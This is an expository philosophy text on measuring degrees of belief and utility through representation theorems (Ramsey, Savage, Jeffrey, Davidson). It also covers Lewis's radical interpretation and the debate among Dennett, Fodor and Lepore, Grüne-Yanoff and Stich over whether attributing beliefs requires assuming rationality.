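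Finally, we use the utilities to measure her degree of belief in rain. Suppose she is indifferent between "wine if it rains, water if not" and "beer if heads, water if tails". The second is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The first is worth her degree of belief in rain multiplied by 1, so her degree of belief is 0.25. If we then see her leave her umbrella at home, we can infer that getting wet would be less than 4 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella.

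Every step assumes that she values a bet at its expected utility. Ramsey did not think people did so exactly. He left some details of his theory unfinished, saying that working them out would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, argues that readers have misunderstood Ramsey partly because they fail to separate the problem of measuring degrees of belief from that of justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. He takes Ramsey's theorem to solve the measurement problem.

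### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem states conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that, if they hold, beliefs and utilities of a certain kind fit those preferences. The best-known one appeared in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. It starts from states, such as rain and no rain, and consequences, such as being wet or dry. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, is the act that makes the woman wet if it rains and leaves her dry and unencumbered if it doesn't. Savage's main axioms are roughly as follows:

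- For any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and these preferences are transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- Her ranking of consequences is the same in every state that she doesn't regard as impossible.
- If she would rather bet on rain than on heads for one prize, she would also rather bet on rain for any other prize.
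- She is not indifferent between all consequences.
- She can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they fit exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, together with a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. The agent prefers one act to another just when its expected utility, calculated from these probabilities and utilities, is higher. If there are infinitely many consequences, the proof needs another axiom. Savage takes Ramsey's steps in a different order, measuring probabilities first. The agent's bets show which of any two events she thinks more likely, and dividing the states into many small events turns this ranking into numbers. Her preferences among gambles then give the utilities.

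Savage also required every assignment of consequences to states to count as an act. This includes constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, such as one that leaves the woman dry and unencumbered even if it rains. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, partly defends the assumption. The woman doesn't have to be able to perform these acts, since she can have preferences about acts that are not open to her. But the more detail the consequences contain, the more of these acts are impossible. No act could result in "getting soaked in a storm" in a state where the weather is fine. Elliott notes that the assumption is more plausible for someone who cares about only two or three differences between outcomes, and that more recent theorems weaken it.

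### When an axiom fails

Some of the axioms, such as transitivity, must hold if any beliefs and utilities are to fit the agent's preferences under expected utility theory. If the woman prefers wine to beer, beer to cider and cider to wine, no three numbers can represent this, because each would have to be greater than the next, and the last greater than the first. In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, take this to suggest that people habitually violate transitivity.

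If she violates the sure-thing principle, different bets give different measurements. Suppose she is indifferent between a beer and a coin-flip for wine or water, as before, which gives beer a utility of 0.5. We then toss two coins that she considers fair and independent. She should be indifferent between "beer if the first coin lands heads, water if not" and "wine if both land heads, water if not", since each is worth 0.25. But suppose she liked the beer partly because it was certain, and now prefers the chance of wine. This choice implies a utility for beer below 0.5. If similar bets put it at 0.4, then her indifference between "wine if it rains" and "beer if heads" implies that her degree of belief in rain is 0.2, whereas the earlier figure for beer implied 0.25. No pair of beliefs and utilities fits all her choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people regularly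 violate expected utility theory in choices like these, which are variants of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

Other failures leave a range of possible utilities and degrees of belief. If she has no settled preference between the beer and any gamble with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of wine, the utility of beer could be anywhere in that range, and her degree of belief in rain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. A range also remains if there are too few events to bet on. An observer who sees only her choice about the umbrella, as in the original problem, can find many pairs of beliefs and preferences that fit it.

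### Several states of mind that fit the same choices

Even when all the axioms hold, the numbers are unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. This goes beyond Savage's axiom that she *ranks* consequences in the same way in every state. Perhaps the woman finds any drink three times as good when it is raining. She would still rank wine above beer and beer above water in all weathers, but her degree of belief in rain could then be 0.1 and all her choices would be the same:

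| | Same utilities in any weather, belief in rain 0.25 | Utilities tripled in rain, belief in rain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wine if rain, water if not | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Beer if heads, water if tails | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × (0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.3 |
| Beer for certain | 0.5 | 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Wine if no rain, water if rain | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

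Each figure in the last column is 1.2 times the figure to its left, so both columns rank the bets in the same order. Her choices reveal how much weight she gives to what happens in the rain, but that weight is the product of a belief and a utility, and we can always raise one and lower the other to get the same product.

We could tell the two cases apart by offering her a choice between rain with wine and dry weather with wine. She would be indifferent in the first case and choose the rain in the second. No one can really offer that choice, but Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had convinced his subject that he had the power of the Almighty and could offer her whole courses of the world. Someone who believed this would have changed her mind about much else too. Richard Jeffrey, who developed a rival version of decision theory in the 1960s, raised a similar difficulty about ordinary gambles,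 since a person who took seriously an offer linking wine to rain might have to change her beliefs about what causes what. Bradley argues that Ramsey's method can be interpreted so that it avoids Jeffrey's objection.

She could also be choosing by a different rule. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), pointed out that unless we assume she maximises expected utility, preferences satisfying the axioms are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose we square each of her degrees of belief, so that 0.25 for rain becomes 0.0625 and 0.75 for no rain becomes 0.5625. These add up to 0.625, not 1 as probabilities would. If we also suppose that she weights each utility by the square root of these new degrees of belief, she makes exactly the same choices.

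The two representations in Zynda's example may describe the same state of mind on different scales, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on this example and proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent. The question matters to anyone who thinks that degrees of belief are real features of a person's mind. If they are only a convenient scale, it isn't clear what we mean when we say that they obey the laws of probability.

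### From a representation to a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg doubt that a theorem about preferences can establish what anyone believes. In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the degrees of belief and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences happen to stay as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he prefers a plan that will keep her safe and acts on it. The theorem still assigns him the beliefs and utilities he had before the blow, which he no longer has. It shows only that his preferences match those of some possible person who maximises expected utility.

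Perhaps no mind could be in such a state, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that this claim requires a further assumption about how beliefs, utilities and preferences are connected. They argue that this assumption is either an empirical claim that the evidence doesn't support or a definition that tells us little about people.

The theorem could be read as an empirical claim that actual people satisfy the axioms and have the beliefs and utilities it assigns them. The experiments on the Allais problem and preference reversal count against this, and so do everyday choices. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. The theory soon becomes empty if we explain such choices by adding exceptions, such as a special satisfaction from saving a large percentage. Beliefs also affect more than preferences. Someone who knows that cockroaches are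 harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk, so her behavior doesn't have to match her beliefs about them.

A weaker claim is that people approximately satisfy the axioms and that the theorem gives roughly the right beliefs and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, are no more detailed and predict people's choices better. An even weaker claim is that the theorem would describe people's beliefs and utilities if their preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg consider this unsupported, because nobody has met such people, and there are many ways they might satisfy the axioms. For example, they might care more about some outcomes when it rains.

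The alternative is to define a person's degrees of belief as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Experiments can't refute a definition, but under this definition, people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief at all. The definition also makes advice to maximise expected utility pointless, since anyone with degrees of belief and utilities in this sense does so automatically.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the best explanation is still that she has the beliefs and desires in the expected utility representation. This is a reasonable answer to Zynda, because squaring beliefs and then taking their square roots complicates the story without explaining anything more. It also answers the Holmes example, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if Moriarty's state of mind produced Holmes's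 orderly preferences. But it doesn't help with people who violate the axioms, for whom the best explanation may be one of the rival theories.

Another response is to stop treating the numbers as descriptions of a mind. Ramsey's *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, drops the psychological reading of his earlier essay and treats the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Thoma, who takes preferences in economic models to summarise choices, says the same about probabilities and utilities. On her view, the tripled utilities are another summary of the same data, and there is no further question about which summary is correct. This avoids the objection, but a summary of the woman's choices doesn't show whether she left her umbrella because she thought rain unlikely or because she doesn't mind getting wet.

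### Lewis's further constraints

David Lewis thought that a person's choices and evidence together would not settle what the person believes and desires. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs and desires. Lewis started from common-sense psychology, and he thought decision theory, minus some frills, was a systematic statement of it. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires under which Karl's behaviour would maximise expected utility at every moment, given all the evidence Karl has had.

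Elliott reconstructs the argument Lewis later gave that many interpretations will pass this test. Consider three possible worlds that agree on everything Karl ever does and everything he ever sees, hears or feels. They might differ only in whether a lost cousin, of whom he will never have news, ended up poor, comfortable or rich. Elliott's numbers give two readings of Karl:

| | Cousin poor | Cousin comfortable | Cousin rich |
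|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: degree of belief | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| First reading: utility | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Second reading: degree of belief | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second reading: utility | 7 | 7 | 5 |

On both readings, Karl's degrees of belief in the three worlds add up to 0.6, and the average utility of those worlds, weighted by degree of belief, is 7. No evidence he could get would distinguish between the three worlds, and nothing he could do would bring about one rather than another. So he makes the same choices throughout his life on both readings, and would have done so if his evidence had been different. But on the first reading he hopes that his cousin is rich and thinks it quite likely, whereas on the second he is certain that his cousin isn't rich and prefers it that way.

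Lewis's solution was to restrict which beliefs and desires an interpreter may attribute. Among interpretations that fit equally well, we should choose the one whose attitudes we would think reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. If he was fond of his cousin and had no reason to rule out his success, the first reading is better. The same constraint can settle the rain example. If the woman has just heard a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of rain, and nothing suggests that wet weather makes her enjoy drinks more, we should say her degree of belief is 0.25 rather than 0.1. Davidson defended a related principle of charity.

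Like Dennett's rule of attributing the beliefs and desires an agent ought to have, Lewis's constraint requires more rationality than the axioms do. Elliott accepts the general approach but notes that Lewis said little about what the constraints were and didn't show that they would be enough.

An interpreter could learn more by considering beliefs and desires separately. If Karl had the beliefs from the first reading and the utilities from the second, the three worlds would be worth 6 on average, while the second reading's beliefs and the first's utilities would make them worth 4.5. So the two readings might predict different choices if the same beliefs were combined with different desires. But this doesn't rule out a reading that reverses both rows of the first, with degrees of belief of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. That reading treats wealth the way the first treats poverty,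 and the pattern of choices favours neither.

Lewis also has an answer to the Holmes example. He held that his theory describes typical people, and that a physical state counts as a certain belief because of what it typically does. If the blow put Holmes's brain into a state that usually makes people behave like Moriarty, then he has Moriarty's beliefs, even though they don't have their usual effects in him. So an individual can depart far from expected utility theory and still have beliefs and desires, as long as typical people follow it closely enough. How closely they follow it is partly an empirical question, and Meacham and Weisberg would say that cumulative prospect theory describes them better.

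Elliott argues that Savage's theorem, which derives a single set of beliefs from preferences, doesn't show that Lewis was wrong. Lewis's interpreter knows what Karl would do if he had different *evidence*, but to discover all his preferences, she would have to know what he would choose if he had different *options*. Suppose Karl has a hundred options, and she wants to know how he ranks the 83rd, which is to sing, against the 84th, which is to dance. She can't tell from watching him choose his favorite of the hundred. If singing and dancing were his only options, this would affect his choice only if he knew it. But a man who believed that he could do nothing except sing or dance would have very unusual beliefs about the world, so his choice would be a poor guide to what he prefers now.

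Elliott allows that small changes to someone's options may barely affect their other beliefs. An offer of wine or beer probably has little effect on them, so the objection doesn't rule out measuring a few degrees of belief as Ramsey did. But it counts against the idea that choices could fix everything a person believes and prefers. Elliott finds the theorems more useful for showing how preferences relate to beliefs and values than how any of these relate to behaviour.

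### A theorem for agents who are often irrational

Elliott had earlier tried to remove some of these theorems' requirements. His *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017) covers agents who make mistakes in logic, have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles.

In the drinks example, suppose the woman is indifferent between a beer, worth 0.5, and "wine if 91 is prime, water if not". She is also indifferent between "beer if heads, water if tails" and "wine if 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself, water if not". Her degree of belief seems to be 0.5 in the first proposition and 0.25 in the second, although they are the same proposition in different words (and false, since 91 is 7 × 13). For Savage, this is a failure of the theory, because the two bets are the same act and she can't value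 them differently. But we could also say that we have measured two inconsistent degrees of belief. This requires us to assume that she values these simple bets correctly given her own beliefs and preferences, but nothing about how she chooses a pension.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition of degree of belief presupposes that an agent's degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If they didn't, the value of a bet would depend on where we put the zero of the utility scale, which was supposed to be arbitrary. We therefore have to specify which parts of the usual structure a theorem for irrational agents keeps.

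On this approach, an agent can be irrational in most of what she does, as long as in some part of her behaviour her choices follow her beliefs and preferences in a known way. This approach doesn't answer Meacham and Weisberg's objection, because we still need a reason to think that her simple bets express her beliefs. But that reason only has to cover the simple bets, and experiments could test whether people handle those more consistently than complicated ones.

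### Inferring meanings as well

Ramsey's method requires the woman to understand what we are offering. If she speaks a language we don't know, we can't describe a bet to her, and we can't use what she says to find out what she believes. What she sincerely says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so we need to know one to infer the other. The umbrella example has the same kind of circularity.

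In "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action" (1980), Davidson tried to work out an agent's beliefs, preferences and the meanings of the agent's sentences together. His evidence was which of two sentences the agent would prefer to be true, which an observer might learn without knowing what either sentence means. He combined this evidence with Jeffrey's decision theory, which needs no special gambles and in which people have preferences among propositions instead of acts. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences.

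The interpreter begins by looking for logical words. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a sentence that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", is the average of the utilities of "it will rain" and "it won't rain", weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is. It therefore lies between those two utilities, unless all three are equal. So if adding a particular word to a sentence always moves it to the other side of some fixed point in the agent's ranking, the word may mean "not". Davidson worked instead with a single connective meaning "not both", because logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it.

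After identifying the logical words, the interpreter can calculate the woman's degrees of belief. Suppose she gives a utility of 0 to the sentence that is certain to be true, −3 to another sentence, S, and 1 to the negation of S. If p is her degree of belief that S is true, then −3p + 1(1 − p) = 0, so p is 0.25. The interpreter now knows how confident she is in S and how much she would dislike its being true, but not yet what S means.

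He then observes what makes her more or less confident. If her degree of belief in S jumps to nearly 1 whenever it starts raining around her, and drops when the rain stops, S probably means that it is raining. Sentences like this help him interpret the words in them, and those words help him interpret sentences about things that nobody can see, such as the price of wine next year. He has to assume that she is mostly right about the weather in front of her, because otherwise he could equally well suppose that S means it is dry and that she is always mistaken.

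Jeffrey's theorem doesn't yield a unique set of beliefs and utilities even from a complete ranking of propositions, and Davidson thought that different theories of what someone means could fit all the evidence. He compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but the temperature is the same. The comparison works well if the rival interpretations differ only in how much they explain by meaning and how much by belief. It seems less convincing for Karl's two attitudes to his cousin, because it matters to Karl which one he has.

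## Arguments that attribution must assume rationality

Ramsey, Lewis and Davidson all had to assume that an agent was rational in some respect before they could work out what she believed and wanted. Several philosophers have argued that this reflects more than an observer's need to start somewhere, and that we cannot attribute beliefs and preferences to an agent at all unless we take her to be largely rational. They mean different things by "rational", so some of their arguments would establish more than others even if they all worked.

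### The argument from prediction

Dennett argued in 1971 that attributions get their predictive power from an assumption of rationality:

- An attribution helps us predict what an agent will do only if it rules out some of the things the agent might do.
- If we attribute beliefs to an agent without assuming that it also believes what follows from them, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid.
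- Therefore, an attribution has predictive power only if we assume that the agent believes what follows from its beliefs.

Dennett gives the example of a mouse with a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. To predict that the mouse will go right, we attribute to it the belief that there is a cat to the left and the belief that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. These beliefs support the prediction only if the mouse puts them together. Logicians call the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" modus ponens, and Dennett says that the mouse must follow this rule even if it has no beliefs about logic. We could also replace the conditional belief with a rule that takes the mouse straight from "cat on the left" to "better not go left", and the prediction would be the same.

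The mouse had to make only one inference, however, whereas Dennett's conclusion requires deductive closure. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, point out that attributions would still have some predictive value if creatures that believed "p" and "if p then q" believed "q" only 87 per cent of the time. A mouse that draws the inference that often, and otherwise picks a hole at random, will pick the correct hole 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a mouse that always picks at random. Fodor and Lepore think that prediction could at most require agents to draw the conclusions they believe are relevant to their plans, and that even this requirement is unrealistically strong. By 1981 Dennett himself required little more, only that the agent be rational enough to reach the particular implications that mattered to its behaviour at the moment.

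Closure can even destroy predictive power, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If p is true, then "p or q" is true, whatever q is. If p is also false, then q must be true. If the woman with inconsistent beliefs about the rain and the cricket believed everything that followed from them, she would believe that her umbrella was made of lead and also that it wasn't, and we couldn't predict anything she did. Most people probably have some inconsistent beliefs, and we can predict them better because they don't draw every conclusion that follows.

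*Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff 2008) proposes a weaker requirement. We have to attribute rules of inference that lead from the agent's beliefs and preferences to what we want to explain. The rules must be general, because a rule that applied on a single occasion would explain nothing, and they must not let the agent infer every proposition. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", whose rules do allow this. From "p" we may infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q" we may infer "q". Anyone who reasoned with "tonk" would believe every proposition, and any behaviour would fit those beliefs.

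The rules don't have to be valid, though. Suppose a man regularly reasons from "if it has rained, the road is wet" and "the road is wet" to "it has rained". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a street cleaner might have wet the road. We can still predict what he will conclude when he sees a wet road. If he reasons this way about everything, and believes that his neighbour always has her light on when she is in, we can also predict that he will think she is at home when he sees the light on.

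Dennett had considered a similar case in 1971, a creature that followed modus ponens on some subjects but not others. He said we could replace modus ponens with narrower rules, one for each subject on which the creature reasoned properly. But as we discovered more flaws, our predictions would become more cumbersome and less certain, until we had dropped the assumption of rationality and were predicting from the design stance.

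This loss arises because the rules are narrow. If the mouse follows modus ponens in general, we can predict how it will respond to a dog or a trap, even if we have never seen it near one. If it has one rule for cats and another for cheese, we have to watch it near a dog before we can predict how it will respond to dogs. The man who affirms the consequent on every subject may reason worse than this mouse, but he is easier to predict. How much we lose by giving up the rationality assumption therefore depends on whether we can find another general rule to replace it.

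Fodor and Lepore argue that we often predict people from reliable regularities alone, without assuming that they are rational. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can exploit this without knowing what is wrong with his planning. We can also predict that strangers will see the Moon as larger when it is near the horizon, although nobody knows how closely the underlying process resembles good reasoning.

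The Moon example is about how things look, and most people who see a large Moon don't believe that it has grown. The chess player is a better example, but Dennett could reply that we can exploit his weakness only because he is otherwise sensible. He takes the pawn we offer as bait because he wants to win pieces and knows how they move. Fodor and Lepore expect this reply and say that nobody has shown that such predictions need a background of rationality. They add that we can predict that tomorrow's newspaper will arrive because the newsboy intends to deliver it and people mostly do what they intend. We don't have to work out whether delivering it is his best option. Doing what one intends is arguably part of being rational, but it requires much less than closure or maximising expected utility.

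### The principle of charity

Davidson's argument is about what makes it possible for a belief to be about one thing rather than another. His principle of charity tells an interpreter to find an agent "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as possible and by the interpreter's own standards. Loving the good includes wanting warmth, love, security and success, and wanting to avoid pain. His argument is roughly as follows:

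- To attribute a mistake to an agent, we have to be able to say what the mistake is about.
- What a belief is about depends on how it fits with the agent's other beliefs and surroundings.
- If most of those other beliefs were false or incoherent, nothing would make the belief about one thing rather than another.
- Therefore, we can attribute mistakes only to agents whose beliefs are mostly true and coherent.

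In an example from 1974, a man sees a ketch and takes it for a yawl. Both are two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. To explain the mistake, Grüne-Yanoff suggests that someone may have disguised the boat, the man's eyesight may be failing, or a normally reliable friend may have told him that boats with the smaller mast there are yawls. Each explanation relies on his being right about other things, such as that there is a boat in front of him and that it has two masts. If he didn't believe that it floated, or that people could sail in it, we would have less and less reason to say that he had a belief about a boat. Davidson doesn't count a false belief against someone's rationality if he had good reasons for it.

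Dennett similarly held that false beliefs arise among true ones. A man who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett also argued that even if the physics of the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus was entirely false, Democritus still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals. Dennett rejected the objection that this theory affected everything Democritus observed and so made his everyday beliefs false too, arguing that Democritus would have kept almost all of those beliefs if he had forgotten his physics or changed his mind about it.

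Fodor and Lepore separate four principles that might be defended as charity: that an agent's beliefs are mostly true, that they are mostly coherent, that the agent believes whatever follows from them, and that it mostly wants what would be good for it. The ketch example supports the first two. It doesn't support the third, because the man can be right about most features of boats without working out what follows from his beliefs. Nor does it show that people choose well, since the woman who took her umbrella only when her degree of belief in rain passed 0.9 might still have been right about rain, umbrellas and nearly everything else.

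Charity may also be no more than a consequence of what the word "belief" means. Dennett claimed in 1971 that a system of false beliefs was a conceptual impossibility, because nothing so defective would deserve to be called a belief system. Fodor and Lepore respond by imagining "shmeliefs", which play the same role as beliefs and can be true or false in the same way, but aren't required by definition to be mostly true. On Dennett's view, people who were wrong about most things would have no beliefs. But they might have shmeliefs, and we could explain their actions by citing those and their preferences.

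To answer this, a defender of charity has to show that a state can't be about anything unless most of the states connected with it are true. Davidson's argument would show this if he is right that what a belief is about depends on the agent's other beliefs. Fodor and Lepore think nobody has ruled out the alternative that each belief has its content independently of the others. For example, a man's thought might be about ketches because of a causal connection between ketches and that kind of thought. He could then be thinking about ketches even if he were wrong about what they are for, who builds them and whether they float.

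### The comparison with measuring length

Davidson also compared attributing preferences to measuring length. We can use numbers for the lengths of rods only because "longer than" is transitive. Numbers could no more represent a cycle of lengths than a cycle of preferences. He concluded that preferences must be transitive too:

- We can assign lengths to objects only if they satisfy a theory on which "longer than" is transitive.
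- Attributing preferences to an agent resembles assigning lengths to objects, in that it requires a theory of how the agent's attitudes fit together.
- Therefore, we can attribute preferences only to agents who largely satisfy a theory on which "preferred to" is transitive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* quotes a 1976 passage in which Davidson asks what it would mean to measure length with numbers if length were not transitive. "We could find or invent an answer", he says, but until we do, we must try to interpret "longer than" as transitive. He says the same of "preferred to". Without transitivity, preferences also seem to lose their connection with choice. Suppose again that a woman prefers wine to beer, beer to cider and cider to wine. If she only chooses a drink she likes at least as much as every other drink on offer, she can't choose when offered all three.

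The philosopher Thomas Schwartz had already proposed an answer in 1972, and Grüne-Yanoff uses it against Davidson. Schwartz's rule excludes an option only if the agent prefers another option to it, directly or through a chain of preferences, and no chain leads back the other way. If the woman also prefers all three drinks to water, the rule allows these choices:

| Drinks on offer | What she may choose |
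|---|---|
| Wine and beer | Wine |
| Beer and cider | Beer |
| Cider and wine | Cider |
| Wine, beer and water | Wine |
| Wine, beer and cider | Any of the three |
| Wine, beer, cider and water | Anything except water |

With this rule, her preferences explain a good deal. If she drinks beer at a bar that has only beer and cider, we can say that she preferred beer to cider and that she would have chosen wine if the bar had offered wine instead of cider. If all three were available, we can't explain why she chose beer, but we can explain why she didn't choose water.

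Observers can also test whether someone follows a rule of this kind. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, state a condition on choices that permits cycles. If someone chooses one option and rejects another, they may not choose the second and reject the first on a different occasion. If the woman were offered all three drinks every evening and only ever took cider, she would violate this condition, because she rejects cider in favour of beer when those are the only two on offer.

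Davidson allowed for occasional lapses, but as Grüne-Yanoff notes, Schwartz's rule covers people who violate transitivity systematically. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She finds the red ball in the first box more attractive than the one in the second, the green ball in the second more attractive than the one in the third, and the blue ball in the third more attractive than the one in the first. Every other pair of same-coloured balls is equally attractive to her. She will prefer the first box to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and we can explain each preference by the ball she finds more attractive.

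Even the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational assumes that we can attribute them to someone. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C, then B, then A again, so that she ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. This argument, which Davidson himself helped to develop in the 1950s, needs other assumptions, such as that she will keep paying however much she has already spent. If these hold, the dealer can use her cyclic preferences to predict what she will do.

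Davidson's comparison shows that we need transitivity to measure preferences with utilities. Without it, we can't use the woman's drinks as the prizes in Ramsey's method or calculate the expected utility of a gamble between them. But we can explain some of her choices without measuring anything. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. If so, an agent could violate Davidson's condition without being irrational.

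### The appeal to natural selection

Dennett thought that natural selection gives us reason to expect rationality. In 1971, he imagined visiting a planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and seem to react to events, but are otherwise as unlike us as possible. If we have reason to think that they evolved by natural selection, we can work out what threatens them and what they need. We can then estimate what goals and information would serve them best, and attribute beliefs and desires accordingly. The economist Ken Binmore made a related argument about preferences in 1994, saying that people with inconsistent preferences will sometimes be wrong and so be at a disadvantage to those who are always right. As an argument for assuming rationality, this becomes:

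- Creatures that have mostly true beliefs and act appropriately on them survive and reproduce better than others.
- Natural selection has therefore made people and other animals largely rational.
- Therefore, anyone who explains their behaviour by their beliefs and preferences must treat them as rational.

However, natural selection doesn't always produce the best design. Fodor and Lepore note that some parts of an evolved creature may be left over from its ancestors and have no use now. Nor did selection necessarily favour every feature an animal has. They point out that sheep evolved and are stupid, but it doesn't follow that selection favoured them for their stupidity. Bad reasoning can also survive in surroundings where it does no harm.

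False beliefs may even do some good. Suppose that one rustle in twenty is a fox, that running away lowers a rabbit's fitness by 1, and that staying put when there is a fox lowers it by 100. Running from a rustle then lowers fitness by 1, while staying put lowers it by 5 on average. A rabbit that believes there is a fox at every rustle will be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still do the best thing. A rabbit that puts the chance of a fox at 0.05 and runs anyway will do equally well. If the two also behave alike in other ways, selection will not favour the one with the more accurate belief.

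Grüne-Yanoff further argues that if selection has made people rational, this is a fact about them that anyone explaining their behaviour should take into account. But it doesn't follow that explaining their behaviour means endorsing it as right, or that nobody could have explained it if they had evolved differently. Fodor and Lepore also think the argument would make rationality an empirical matter, and joke that if it worked, philosophers could refute scepticism about knowledge by consulting the fossil record.

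Prediction may require only that people are in fact mostly rational. Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five was, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The others might mishear the question, refuse to cooperate or misspeak. He said the prediction worked because people are well enough designed to get the answer right and to want to do so. In 1981 he again appealed to evolution to explain why the intentional strategy works reliably with people. This plausibly explains why the strategy succeeds so often, but it doesn't show that the strategy must fail with a creature that evolved to reason badly in some regular way.

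### A starting assumption or a necessary condition

We can use the rationality assumption in two ways. The first is to start with it because it is convenient, and weaken it when its predictions fail. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer advised researchers to do this by starting with a situation in which game theory makes a bold prediction, looking for plausible explanations if people behave differently, and extending the theory to include those explanations. The second is to treat rationality as a necessary condition, so that we can't explain someone's behaviour by beliefs and preferences at all unless it is rational.

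Those who think attribution must assume rationality often point out that an agent's choices fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences, and say that only this assumption can narrow them down. Grüne-Yanoff agrees that observers need some assumptions to start with. But scientists in other fields also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they use criteria such as simplicity and plausibility without supposing that the theory they choose is the only possible explanation.

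Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home after a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain. An observer who expected her to make the best choice might think that she hadn't heard the forecast, or that she minded getting wet less than he had thought. Dennett observed that people usually try explanations like these before they question someone's rationality. But suppose she can repeat the forecast, complains all day about being wet, and does the same whenever the forecast chance is between 50 and 90 per cent. The observer can then stop assuming that she makes the best choice, and suppose that she takes her umbrella only when her degree of belief that it will rain passes 0.9. Her words and complaints are still evidence of what she believes and prefers.

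Someone explaining an agent's choices can't give up every assumption about her at once. If her choices had no regular connection with what she said, noticed or complained about, there would be nothing for her beliefs and preferences to explain. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that explanation needs such regularity but denies that this is a requirement of rationality. Norms of rationality concern how agents ought to reason, whereas the need for general rules applies to whoever constructs the explanation, as it does in physics. He adds that a man who regularly affirms the consequent is no more rational by any norm than one who follows no rule at all, although we can explain only the first man's reasoning.

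The claim that there are no norms for ranking bad reasoning seems wrong. Taking an umbrella only when rain is almost certain is a better policy than taking it only when sunshine is almost certain, and expected utility can measure the difference. But this doesn't undermine his main point, because an observer who knew which policy someone followed could predict her choices equally well under either.

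Dennett held that we abandon the intentional stance in extreme cases, when it leaves someone's behaviour too unpredictable. In his example, an asylum attendant might get a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion to eat by telling him not to. Dennett regarded this as a kind of design stance, because the attendant relies on a known pattern of responses instead of asking what it would be sensible for the patient to do. But the trick seems to work only if the patient understands the suggestion and believes that the attendant wants him to leave his food. If rationality is only a starting assumption for attributing beliefs, the attendant is still explaining the patient's behaviour by his beliefs, having learned how this patient acts on them, but this is ruled out if rationality is a necessary condition.

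## Explaining agents who reason badly

When a boy at a lemonade stand gives us too little change, we usually suppose that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us out of 2 cents. The philosopher Stephen Stich uses this example in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) to dispute Dennett's claim that people look for unusual beliefs or preferences before they question someone's rationality. Stich argues that we constantly attribute beliefs to people whose reasoning we know to be faulty.

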